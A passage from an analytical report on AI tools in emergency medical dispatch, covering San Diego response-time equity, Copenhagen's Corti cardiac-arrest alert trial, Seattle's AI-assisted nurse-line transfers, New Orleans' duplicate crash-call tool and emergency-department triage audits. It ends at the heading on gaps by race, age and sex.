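San Diego's audit comes closest to checking a deployed system by area. From fiscal year 2023 to 2025, fire crews reached 81% of the most urgent medical incidents in District 3 within the city's standard of 6 minutes 30 seconds, but only 57% in Districts 1 and 5. District 3 had the most incidents and District 5 the fewest, a pattern one would expect where stations are placed according to demand.

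The audit did not assess positioning software. Its figures are for fire crews, and the auditors did not analyse ambulance response times. Council districts are also large enough for district figures to hide a badly served neighbourhood. Flevoland's evaluation gives results only for the whole region. It is unclear whether anyone has fully audited a deployed positioning system by neighbourhood. Limited access to commercial software is another obstacle, and van Buuren and colleagues could not obtain all the details of Optima Live, an earlier relocation product. The NZ Herald reported that software from the same company, Optima, uses traffic, weather and road quality to work out how to meet response times in different suburbs.

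A proper audit would compare actual response times by neighbourhood before and after the software was introduced, separately for each priority level. This would need a lot of data, especially if the policy is close to the limit set by the fairness rule. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that halving the distance to that limit roughly quadruples the number of observations needed. Cardiac arrests in a single neighbourhood are too rare to provide that many, so auditors would have to pool several years, combine similar neighbourhoods or use response times for all urgent calls as a proxy.

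## Copenhagen: software that listens for cardiac arrest

An ambulance stationed nearby does little for a patient in cardiac arrest if nobody on the phone recognises the arrest. The chance of survival falls by roughly 10% for every minute without resuscitation, so someone at the scene usually has to start chest compressions before a crew arrives. That person is often the caller, who may not know what to do until the dispatcher gives instructions.

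Arrests are hard to recognise by phone. The patient is unconscious, so the dispatcher depends on a bystander, who may mistake the gasps that can follow an arrest for normal breathing. Arrests are also rare, accounting for about 1% of emergency calls in Copenhagen, and each of the city's 65 or so dispatchers handles only 10 to 20 a year. According to early slides from Region Hovedstaden, the authority that runs health care in the Danish capital, there were about 1,300 arrests a year. Callers recognised about 30% of them and staff recognised most of the others, but some 230 went unrecognised. The share of arrests recognised ranges from 46% to 98% between dispatch centres, according to *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle*.

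In 2016 the region's ambulance service began working with Corti, a Danish start-up, on a machine-learning model that could recognise more of these arrests.

### How a call becomes an alert

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software works. A neural network transcribes the call, and a separate classifier uses the transcript to estimate the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. The classifier updates this estimate every second, using everything said so far. When the probability passes a preset threshold, a warning appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

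Corti trained the system on recordings of emergency calls from 2014, and nobody wrote rules for which words matter. In an example from the service's researchers, the system's estimated probability of cardiac arrest rises if the caller says that the patient is unconscious, and rises again if the caller mentions blue lips. Together, the two answers set off the alert.

An earlier version also used background sounds, because gasping is a strong sign of cardiac arrest. But passing buses and scraping chairs made similar noises and caused many false alarms. To make the alerts more credible, the developers restricted the model to speech, even though this meant losing some real evidence.

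The software can warn of a cardiac arrest but never reports that a call is not about one, so it cannot contradict a dispatcher who correctly suspects an arrest. However, a dispatcher's suspicion can set off a false alert, because questions about breathing and consciousness make the conversation sound more like a call about an arrest.

### The trial of 2018–2019

The model first did well on recordings. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study of 108,607 Copenhagen calls in which the model recognised 84.1% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers recognised 72.5%. The median time to recognition was 44 seconds for the model and 54 seconds for dispatchers.

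*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) then tested whether live alerts helped dispatchers. Between September 2018 and December 2019 the service received 226,130 emergency calls, but its servers were too small for the load, so the model processed only 169,049 of the calls. It flagged 5,847 as suspected arrests, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of these. Dispatchers saw the alert in about half of the randomised calls. In the rest, the software recorded the alert but hid it.

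The researchers used the national cardiac arrest registry to check which patients had had an arrest. They removed 4,283 false alarms and 305 other calls, such as repeat calls and calls where someone had already started cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). That left 654 calls to analyse.

| Result | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
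| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant (P = .15 for recognition). The recognition figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points.

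That 90.5% is high partly because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, which probably sounded like arrests to the dispatchers too. Among all 1,110 arrests in the processed calls, dispatchers recognised 77.5% and the model flagged 85.0%. The model therefore performed about as well on new calls as it had on the old recordings. But only 17.8% of its alerts were for actual arrests, compared with 55.8% of the cases dispatchers suspected.

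### The cost of obeying every alert

Blomberg and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests, the 22 they missed with the alert on screen and the 32 they missed with it hidden. They would also have sent 1,519 more full cardiac arrest responses, each consisting of an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor on board, to patients who were not in arrest. These extra responses would have amounted to about 28 for each extra arrest recognised, or about three a day across a region of 1.8 million people. Acting on every alert would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%.

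Counting all the false alerts overstates their burden. Dispatchers had already sent a full response to the other 2,764 patients with false alerts, presumably because those calls worried them.

The ratio may also be better than 28 to 1. Across all 1,110 arrests, the model's higher sensitivity implies at least 83 extra recognitions, which would bring the ratio down to about 18 to 1. But most of the additional arrests were in calls that the trial excluded, and an alert does little good if someone has already started CPR.

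Of the 1,573 alerts that would have changed what the dispatcher did, 54 (3.4%) were real arrests, or about 28 false alerts for every real one. By the alert threshold, C / (C + L), following these alerts is therefore worthwhile if failing to recognise an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an unnecessary full response.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much recognition improves survival. If it raised a patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points (an invented figure), the 54 extra recognitions would save 2.7 lives, with about 560 extra responses for each life saved. That would be a good trade unless more than about one in 560 of those responses led to another patient's death, a risk that depends on how many crews are free.

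Blomberg and colleagues describe obeying an alert as sending the full response at once, but Amann and colleagues describe a protocol in which the dispatcher first asks again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. Asking again takes fewer resources than sending the full response, and a 3.4% chance of cardiac arrest easily justifies it. This protocol might avoid many of the 1,519 extra responses, although a confused caller could still give the wrong answer twice.

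The designers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer arrests, because they considered a missed arrest much more harmful. However, Zicari and colleagues found no justification for the particular balance the designers had chosen, and called for a firm decision on it.

### Why the alerts changed so little

Dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert when it was visible and 22 seconds after when it was hidden, which is the clearest sign that the alerts had little effect. If dispatchers had acted on each correct alert immediately, they would have recognised the arrests about 20 seconds sooner.

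Amann and colleagues write that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted" on the alerts. This is harsher than the figures warrant, since dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert. Most of the other alerts they saw were false, and they were usually right not to act on those. The criticism applies to the 22 arrests they missed and the lost seconds.

Several explanations are plausible, and the trial cannot separate them:

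- **False alarms.** More than four in five alerts were wrong, which teaches people to discount them.
- **No explanation.** The screen did not show which words had triggered the alert or how confident the model was.
- **Little training.** The lead researcher introduced the system at four staff meetings, with an hour's training at each, followed by a one-month pilot. Blomberg and colleagues say that in hindsight they should have done more.
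- **A high starting point.** Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, suggest that Copenhagen's dispatchers were already too good for the alerts to add much.

Dispatchers also had little chance to learn when to trust the software. With 22 missed arrests among about 65 dispatchers over 16 months, each dispatcher would have seen an alert that correctly contradicted them about once every four years. Even then, they might never have learned that the alert was right, because ambulance crews had no structured way to tell dispatchers what they found.

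Zicari and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring dispatchers to obey the software's alerts. They argue that a patient is harmed just as much when a dispatcher ignores a correct alert as when a machine overrules a correct dispatcher, so patients could die if dispatchers have a right to ignore alerts. This is a serious argument, especially because the software never overrules a dispatcher who suspects an arrest. But it covers only the patients in arrest. Requiring dispatchers to send the full response would also lead to the 1,519 extra responses, which would burden everyone else who needs an ambulance. Requiring them to repeat the questions about breathing and consciousness would provide much of the benefit with far less burden on other patients.

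### What the trial did not measure

The trial measured whether dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests, which is a proxy for saving lives. It did not test whether alerts reduced deaths or brain damage, the irreversible harms the system is meant to prevent. The paper reports that hearts started beating again in 31.8% of patients when alerts were visible and 28.9% when they were not, but only as a characteristic of the two groups. The difference could easily be due to chance.

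The service's researchers told Zicari and colleagues that a study of patient outcomes would have needed several centres or about eight years. That is a fair reason for not doing one, because few patients survive and an alert would have only a small effect on survival. It does not explain why the service began using the system routinely in autumn 2020, before publishing the trial and with no larger one planned, as far as Zicari and colleagues reported.

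The trial also reported no results by language, ethnicity, age or sex, so it cannot be used to measure the group error gap, the relevant measure of equity here. The service did not compare individual dispatchers either, saying that this was not part of the task, the numbers were too small and a comparison might have damaged the dispatchers' cooperation.

### The Z-Inspection assessment

Zicari and colleagues examined the system using Z-Inspection, their own method for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy. About 30 people took part, including philosophers, doctors, lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists. They worked through scenarios of how callers, dispatchers and crews would encounter the software, and described any problems in their own words. Four groups then separately matched these problems to the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, and merged their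 results into ten ethical issues at a joint workshop.

The assessment was only partly independent. The paper calls it a self-assessment by outside experts together with the ambulance service, and Blomberg and Christensen, who ran the trial, co-wrote it. The team left Corti out to avoid conflicts of interest. It signed no confidentiality agreement with the company, so it could not inspect the model, but it reproduced the trial's findings from anonymised data.

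The team heard at a workshop that the model missed more arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect. The speech-recognition network could transcribe only Danish, so it tried to match all speech to Danish words. Dispatchers often also speak English or German, so they could sometimes recognise an arrest that the software missed. The team also heard at the workshop that the model did worse when the caller was not beside the patient.

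These reports don't include error rates, so the size of the gap is unknown. The gap probably had little effect on patients during the trial, because the alerts made little difference to anyone. If dispatchers learned to act on the alerts, Danish speakers would benefit most and the gap in survival could widen, even if nobody did worse than before. Other callers would do worse only if the extra responses used up ambulances, or if dispatchers began to feel reassured when there was no alert.

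The team worried that the recordings used as **training data** did not represent the whole population. The patients in the trial were mostly older men, and there were no data on race or ethnicity. The team also questioned whether having mostly older men was a bias, since older men have the most cardiac arrests. Even if the data reflect the true mix of patients, the model could still be less accurate for smaller groups, and only separate error rates for each group would show whether it is.

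The team recommended showing dispatchers what had triggered each alert. But Amann and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the assessment, later cited experiments suggesting that explanations do not necessarily make people more likely to follow a model and can make its mistakes harder to spot. Explanations also take time to read, and dispatchers have very little time during a cardiac arrest.

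The regional research ethics committee waived approval for the trial. Dispatchers gave written consent, but callers and patients did not, and callers were not told that software was analysing their calls. The team asked whether there should have been a formal review and some substitute for the patients' consent. The system lacked a CE mark, the European certification for medical devices, and the team advised the service to ask the authorities whether the system needed one.

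The service replied that it had followed the applicable laws. It had consulted dispatchers about the design of the alert but not callers or patients, reasoning that the patients are clinically dead and that callers do not care how the dispatcher's screen looks. This reasoning addresses only screen design, and callers may still care whether the software recognizes their speech correctly.

### Languages with few recorded arrests

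Corti's pilots in other countries suggest that the model needs a lot of speech data in each language. The European Emergency Number Association's *Detecting Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Using Artificial Intelligence*, which its staff wrote with staff of Corti, gives the reduction in missed arrests as 42.3% for Danish (7,211 hours of training data), 19.6% for English (524 hours), 3.9% for Italian (95 hours) and 5.5% for French (81 hours).

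These percentages are not all comparable. The Danish figure matches a relative reduction, from 27.5% of arrests missed to 15.9%, whereas the report's text gives the French and Italian figures in percentage points. The Danish improvement is 11.6 points, so the advantage of more data looks about two- to threefold, not eight- to elevenfold. The countries also differed in their protocols and the quality of their records.

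The problem is harder in Wales, because the ambulance service there takes calls in both English and Welsh. Sujan and colleagues planned a study of the Corti system in Wales before any live use. At the time, Corti had trained the system on American and Australian English, Danish and Swedish, and was testing it on British English. Corti had not trained it on Welsh, and Sujan and colleagues warn that there may be too few Welsh-language calls about cardiac arrest to do so.

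The protocol deals with this through a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Corti would have to show that the system could handle calls in Welsh. The researchers planned to interview 15 to 20 staff and test the software in simulation. Two of the protocol's six authors worked for Corti, which gave the study access to the development process but also meant that the company helped judge its own product.

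Small numbers make the problem hard to measure as well as hard to fix. If 2% of callers in a city with Copenhagen's 1,300 arrests a year spoke a particular minority language, they would account for about 26 arrests a year. Estimating the model's sensitivity for those callers to within 5 percentage points would take nearly 200 arrests, or more than seven years of calls, so a service could run the software for years without knowing whether it works for them.

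As a more practical safeguard, Zicari and colleagues suggest warning the dispatcher when a call is unlike those the model was trained on. Detecting that a caller is speaking Welsh requires far less data than recognising a cardiac arrest from a call in Welsh. Welsh speakers would still not benefit from the alerts, but the dispatcher would know not to take the lack of an alert as a sign that there was no cardiac arrest.

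### Evidence and use since the trial

Later research has mostly confirmed that such models can recognise arrests quickly, but has not settled whether they help dispatchers. A review by Puticiu and colleagues describes an observational study of 851 cardiac arrest calls, in which a model recognised 36% of the arrests within the first minute, compared with 25% for dispatchers, and was 28 seconds faster on average. The review says that the Copenhagen trial "further validated" live support, but cites the recognition rates of 93.1% and 90.5% without mentioning that the difference was not statistically significant. A 2026 systematic review, also called *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, found only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response.

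Corti has also worked on other conditions. Præhospitalt Center's *Årsrapport 2024*, a research report from the neighbouring region of Zealand, describes a stroke model tested on calls to the capital's medical helpline. The model recognised 63% of stroke calls, while staff recognised 52.7%. The cardiac arrest trial showed that such an advantage may not improve the decisions staff make with the model's help. Beekman's *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026) reports that dispatchers in Seattle use a Corti product to help decide which callers to pass to a nurse line.

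The Copenhagen authorities presented the cardiac arrest system as a success. Region Hovedstaden's catalogue *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021) describes it under a heading that translates as "Artificial intelligence saves more lives" and says it is in regular use as decision support. Freddy Lippert, then the ambulance service's director and a co-author of the trial, says in the catalogue that the system makes it possible to recognise 10% more arrests. That figure refers to what the model can detect. The catalogue omits the trial's finding that dispatchers did not recognise a significantly greater share of arrests with the model's help, and no study had shown that the system saved lives.

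In February 2022, Amann and colleagues still described the system as in use. There appears to be no later public statement on whether the service kept or withdrew it, so it is unclear whether Copenhagen's dispatchers still see the alerts in 2026.

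## Seattle and New Orleans: AI that screens emergency calls

Corti's software in Copenhagen could only raise a caller's priority, by warning of a possible cardiac arrest. A dispatcher who followed a mistaken warning would send a crew to someone who did not need it, which is over-triage. The live prompts that Corti supplies to Seattle instead identify callers who could do without an immediate ambulance, so a dispatcher who follows a mistaken prompt delays an ambulance for someone who needs it immediately. This is under-triage, and it can cause irreversible harm.

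### How callers reach the nurse line

In February 2022 the Seattle Fire Department, which handles the city's 911 medical calls, began transferring callers with minor problems to nurses in Texas. American Medical Response (AMR), the private contractor that provides most of the city's basic ambulance transport, runs the nurse line. The nurses can give advice, set up a virtual appointment, book a ride-share car to a clinic or order an ambulance. At launch, the Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected to transfer about 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year.

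At first, dispatchers chose these callers without AI. The department had worked with Corti since 2019 but used the AI only to review completed calls, for example to check that dispatchers had asked the right questions. It introduced live prompts in December 2023. Beekman reports that the software now analyses every 911 medical call and shows the dispatcher a message when it classes a call as suitable for the nurse line. Dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring the message.

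The prompts come from machine learning. The city's 2019 agreement with Corti describes an application that trains itself on real calls. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the city council a prompt can depend on the caller's words, pace and tone. The Copenhagen model, by contrast, worked only from a transcript.

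Callers transferred to the nurse line lose the guaranteed limit on how long an ambulance can take. Until 2022, AMR had to reach 911 patients within an hour. When the nurse line opened, the department changed the contract to remove the time limit for ambulances ordered by a nurse, and the city stopped tracking how long they took. Programme data reported by The Seattle Times in March 2026 show that most callers whom the nurses assess still go to hospital in an AMR ambulance.

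### A 32% rise in transfers

In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. A department spokesperson told Beekman in May 2026 that the increase was actually 32%. Corti says the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

The rise could be good or bad for patients. The extra transfers reduced over-triage if dispatchers had been sending ambulances to people whom a nurse could have helped, but increased under-triage if some of the extra callers urgently needed an ambulance. Only data on patient outcomes could show how the transfers affected patients, and in May 2026 the department had no outcome measures to share. The rise may not be entirely due to the prompts, since the department says it is also getting more calls.

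Sayre had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others, but he said at a 2025 symposium that this had not happened. Consistency matters for equity because people with the same complaint should have the same chance of getting an ambulance, whoever answers the phone. It is also the only measure of equity on which Seattle has reported a result. There appear to be no published error rates by language, race or disability.

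Dispatchers can transfer more callers without becoming more alike in how often they do so. Suppose one dispatcher transfers 5% of callers and another transfers 15%. If both rates rise by 32%, to 6.6% and 19.8%, the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 13.2.

Sayre nevertheless told the symposium that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. The results do not support that confidence, because the prompts had failed to achieve their stated purpose and nobody had shown that patients did better or even as well. Prompts on serious calls might still be useful if they alerted dispatchers to missed emergencies, but prompts to lower the priority of such calls would be much more dangerous than the present ones.

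### The 2019 warning and the missing review

A city technology officer warned the fire department about bias in 2019, when it was first experimenting with AI on medical calls. She knew of research showing that AI could worsen bias by race and gender, and worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). Her recommendations included a plan for telling the public. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that her memo also covered accents and disabilities, and that the department had not addressed the warning when it began using AI on live calls.

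Evidence about speech software supports such a warning. The Copenhagen assessors were told that Corti's model missed more cardiac arrests when callers had a heavy dialect or did not speak Danish. Bender and Muldowney, in the newsletter *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, raise the same concern about Seattle callers whose accent, disability or distress affects their speech.

The direction of the error is harder to predict in Seattle, however. If the software fails to recognize a caller's speech and produces no prompt, the dispatcher handles the call as usual and the caller loses nothing. If it misses only the phrase that signals danger, it may prompt the dispatcher to transfer someone who is seriously ill. Callers with a strong accent could therefore get fewer transfers than others or more wrong ones. Measuring the group error gap would show which, but this requires patient outcomes for each group.

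The public learned of the prompts only in June 2026, when The Seattle Times published Beekman's investigation. The department confirmed that it had not told callers about them or held a public review. Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise social justice concerns, but the city had never assessed the prompts under it. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman that he did not know "how you escape a surveillance review."

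The department's explanation is that the system stores no audio and does not identify callers, according to *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026). That article credits the original investigation to the wrong outlet, so its account calls for some caution. Even if the account is accurate, the explanation is weak, because the ordinance, as Beekman describes it, covers analysing people as well as observing them, and the software analyses every caller.

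The department's ordinary dispatch software went through the process, but the AI that advises dispatchers which callers can wait did not. The Seattle Office of City Auditor audited the dispatch software's compliance in 2022 and made 19 recommendations, including data-sharing agreements with every organisation that receives the data.

In September 2026 the council's public safety committee questioned fire officials, who said the University of Washington was evaluating the AI but gave no details. A few days earlier the Seattle Fire Department had produced its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) for a pilot called Corti Assistant. The assessment may concern a note-taking tool for crews, which the department had promised to put through the full city process. It is unclear whether it covers the call prompts.

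The 2019 memo became public on 5 November 2026. Experts then called on the department to suspend the prompts until it completed a public evaluation. As of early December, the city does not appear to have announced a decision to suspend, change or formally approve them.

### Pamela Hogan's death

Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old Seattle woman, died in 2022 after waiting more than ten hours for an ambulance that a nurse had ordered. A dispatcher had transferred her without the live prompts, which did not begin until December 2023, about 20 months after her calls. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, wrongly says that the AI contributed to a wrongful death lawsuit.

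Hogan's case is relevant because the contract terms that allowed her wait still apply to the callers whom the AI now singles out. According to Beekman's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait*, Hogan called 911 on 8 April 2022 with severe knee pain. She told the nurse that she could not walk, eat, drink or reach the bathroom. The nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended that she get care within four hours.

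Hogan called 911 four more times that evening. Dispatchers told her to keep waiting, and nobody transferred her back to a nurse. When she mentioned her congestive heart failure, a dispatcher replied, "We are not going to play that game." By the time the ambulance arrived, she was no longer answering her phone, and the crew left after three minutes, apparently without seeing her. Her body was found six weeks later.

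The parties disputed whether the delay killed her. There was no autopsy, and the medical examiner gave probable heart disease as the cause. Lawyers for the city and AMR pointed to calls from her phone about two days later, which suggest she outlived the wait. Medical experts for her estate argued that lying immobile for so long had probably worsened her heart condition. The judge refused to dismiss the case and found that the city owed her a duty of care. In summer 2026 the estate dropped the city from the lawsuit and settled with AMR on confidential terms, so no jury decided the question.

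The original transfer may have been a reasonable response to a call about a painful knee. The clearer failure was that nobody reassessed the patient when she later reported a heart condition. The service needed a rule requiring a full assessment whenever a patient calls again or reports a new symptom. A better prompt at the start of the first call would not have fixed this.

### The department's defence

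KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) quotes Scoggins saying the department has "only so many units" and faces "a rapidly rising call load." The department stresses that dispatchers, not the AI, make the final decision.

The shortage is a serious argument for diverting minor cases, which can save lives when few crews are free. Even councilmember Bob Kettle, who has led the criticism, supports the idea of a nurse line. But this argument applies when units are scarce, and Scoggins said the prompts respond to how callers speak and what they say. He mentioned no link to the number of units available.

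Each transfer to a nurse also saves less than it appears to. If most callers the nurses assess end up in an ambulance anyway, the transfer often only delays the trip. The delay can spare a fire crew and move the trip to a quieter hour, but the trip still requires an ambulance.

Scarcity also does not explain why the transferred callers lost their time limit. The threshold formula suggests that a limit would make the nurse line easier to defend. A transfer is justified only if the chance of a true emergency is below C / (C + L), where C is the harm of a needless dispatch and L is now the harm of wrongly transferring a true emergency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 1 and that L is 100 when the ambulance may take ten hours, but 20 when it must come within an hour. The threshold is then about 1% without the limit and about 5% with it, so a service that guarantees a prompt ambulance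 to anyone the nurse thinks needs one can safely transfer more callers.

The argument that dispatchers keep the final say also has some merit. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers who saw Corti's alerts behaved much like those who did not, so people can disregard such software. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates, a non-profit, told Beekman it was important that Seattle does not penalise dispatchers for doing so.

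But the department cannot credit the prompts with a 32% increase in transfers and also treat them as having little influence. If they caused the increase, they changed what happened to many callers, and their accuracy matters even though a person approved each transfer. Otherwise, the city is paying Corti about $260,000 a year without clear evidence of a benefit. Dispatchers can correct a bad prompt only if they notice it is bad, and in Seattle they rarely find out how a transferred caller fared.

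### Why wrong transfers go unnoticed

When a crew is dispatched needlessly, it examines the patient and records that the problem was minor. Nicoletta and colleagues could calculate Quebec's over-triage rate from such records. Seattle's data contain no comparable record when a caller is wrongly transferred to a nurse. No crew sees the patient at the start, and the city does not track the wait if the nurse later orders an ambulance. If the patient dies at home, nothing automatically connects the death to the transfer.

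Scoggins told the committee that tracking was up to AMR and that, because dispatchers had identified these calls as less serious, "they are now out of our system." This reasoning is circular because the dispatchers' decision, which might be wrong, becomes the reason not to collect the information that would show whether it was. It also leaves the data with AMR, which used to have to meet the time limit.

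The missing information could also affect the software. If Corti trains its model on dispatchers' past decisions, the training data will count every unnoticed wrong transfer as correct. The automated review of completed calls would not catch these errors, because a dispatcher can ask every required question and still send a seriously ill patient to the nurse line.

A small sample of transferred callers would not be enough to show that the transfers are safe. If the city checked hospital and death records for a random sample of 300 and found no missed emergencies, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At 10,000 transfers a year, the upper end of the department's original forecast, that would mean 100 missed emergencies a year. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000 with no missed emergencies.

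The department could count repeat 911 calls from transferred patients and review each one as a warning sign. Callers who are getting worse or still waiting often call again, as Hogan did four times. Those calls come back to the department's own dispatchers, so it would not need data from AMR. This would miss people who are too ill to call or who give up, so the department would still need to follow up a sample.

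Restoring the time limit may be harder. The city signed a new five-year contract with AMR in September 2025, and Scoggins said AMR would have to agree to any change before the contract expires. Kettle wants the city to track the waits and consider time standards, which some other cities with nurse lines already have. According to EMS1, Tim Burgess, who was deputy mayor when the city stopped tracking, now thinks this was a mistake.

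### New Orleans and the 200-metre rule

New Orleans uses AI on 911 calls under much narrower conditions. The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the city's emergency call centre, bought the tool from Carbyne, a call-centre software company, to handle duplicate reports. The agency's director, Karl Fasold, says in WWL's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each car crash brings 20 or more calls. Carbyne's co-founder, Alex Dizengof, points out in Governing that when those calls fill the queue, someone reporting a heart attack has to wait behind them.

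Suppose 20 crash calls arrive just before a call about a cardiac arrest. If five operators spend a minute on each, the caller reporting the arrest waits four minutes to speak to anyone. That is long enough to destroy much of the patient's chance of survival.

Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) sets out how the tool works. It operates only after someone has reported a crash and the centre has notified responders. Two further conditions must then hold:

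- every human operator is busy
- the new call comes from within 200 metres of the reported crash

An automated voice asks whether the person is calling about the accident at that location. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human operator. If the answer is yes, the voice says that the centre knows about the crash, asks callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line, and tells others they may hang up. The centre keeps a recording of the call either way. The conditions are fixed rules, though recognising a spoken "yes" presumably relies on machine learning.

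In early August 2026, the Shreveport Times' *New Orleans using AI to answer 911 calls instead of human dispatchers* (2026) said that the city would use AI instead of a human to answer 911 calls. It described the tool as new and still in testing, although the agency had used it since autumn 2023. The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek were among the outlets that ran similar stories, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

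The newspaper issued a correction on 10 August. The new version, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026), gives the two conditions correctly but says that the tool handles calls "mainly" about car incidents, while the agency says it handles only those calls. The agency complained that the reporter had never contacted it and that the error had damaged public trust. A false report like this could do harm if it makes people hesitate to call 911.

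### A different emergency near the crash

A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.6 hectares, which in a city can include many homes. Someone inside it may well be calling about something else, such as a relative who has collapsed. If all the operators are busy, that caller hears the automated question first. The call goes back to the human queue if the caller answers "no", describes the collapse or says nothing. Sending silent calls back protects callers who are choking or hiding from an attacker.

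The harm to this caller is probably small, because no operator was free to answer anyway. It depends on whether the caller keeps their place in the queue, which the agency's explanation leaves out. A caller who keeps their place loses almost nothing and benefits from having fewer crash calls ahead of them, but if callers are sent to the back, the tool could add minutes to the wait of the people it is supposed to help.

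A mistaken "yes" is more dangerous. A frightened person who hears the word "accident" might agree while thinking of a fall at home, and someone who is hard of hearing or speaks little English might agree without understanding. Either caller could then hear that help is already on its way and hang up. A second crash within the 200 metres could cause the same confusion.

Duplicate calls can also contain new information. The first caller may have seen only two damaged cars, while the tenth knows that one is on fire or that a child is trapped. The invitation to stay on the line is meant for such callers, but they have to recognise that their information is new. Asking directly whether anyone is trapped, or whether there is another emergency, would take a few seconds and guard against missing either.

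The agency says its compliance team has audited the tool heavily, but its explanation gives no error rates. The most useful figure would be the share of callers who said "yes" but had a separate emergency or important new information, which the agency could find by reviewing its recordings. This makes the New Orleans tool easier to audit than Seattle's prompts, whose mistakes often become visible only after the call ends.

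### AI in other US call centres

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a December 2026 survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The share using it on live emergency calls must be smaller, since the figure includes centres that are only evaluating it. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks, such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

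Some of these tasks are less routine than they sound, because a mistranslated symptom can lower a caller's priority just as a bad prompt can. Some centres also use AI for more than routine work. Beekman reports that the 911 agency in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, recently began using AI agents to answer its non-emergency line and also uses an AI assistant on emergency calls. The 42% figure includes both such assistants and transcription tools that centres are still evaluating, without distinguishing between them.

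## Severity ratings by machine: what audits have found

When patients reach an emergency department, a nurse sorts them again by rating how urgently each needs a doctor. Hospitals can check these ratings more easily than Seattle can check its transfers to the nurse line, because the patient stays in the building and the medical record shows what treatment followed. Researchers have used such records to audit nurses' ratings and to study a machine-learning aid that advises nurses. Tests for bias in language models mostly use invented cases, which have no treatment records to check the ratings against.

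### How often nurses misjudge urgency

The Emergency Severity Index, the five-level decision table that most US emergency departments use, relies heavily on the nurse's judgement. Its only objective data are vital signs such as blood pressure, according to ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians. The nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take, and that number decides between levels 3, 4 and 5, so these levels are closer to a forecast of workload than of danger. A blood test and a scan count as two resources, while pills and crutches count as none.

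In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) checked nurses' ratings for 5.3 million adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to 21 emergency departments in northern California run by the health system Kaiser Permanente. The researchers wrote rules that compare each rating with the treatment the patient then received. The rules count a level 3 patient as under-triaged if the patient then needed a drug or procedure for a critical illness, and a level 2 or 3 patient as over-triaged if the patient used fewer than two resources. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the rules' classifications agreed with them 96% of the time.

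By these rules, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of all visits and over-triaged 28.9%. The under-triage rate is low only because few patients are critically ill. Among patients who needed critical treatment, nurses rated 34.1% at level 3 or a less urgent level. Some of these were stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs but received level 4, and delay can cause them permanent brain damage. Among patients who did not need critical treatment, nurses rated 16.6% at level 1 or 2.

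Sax and colleagues considered only about a third of the under-triaged visits clinically meaningful. One common error was assigning level 3 to patients who needed concentrated sugar solution, the treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. This happened in nearly 12,000 visits, and more than half of these patients were taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. A simple note about those medicines on the nurse's screen could have flagged the danger.

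### Gaps by race, age and sex

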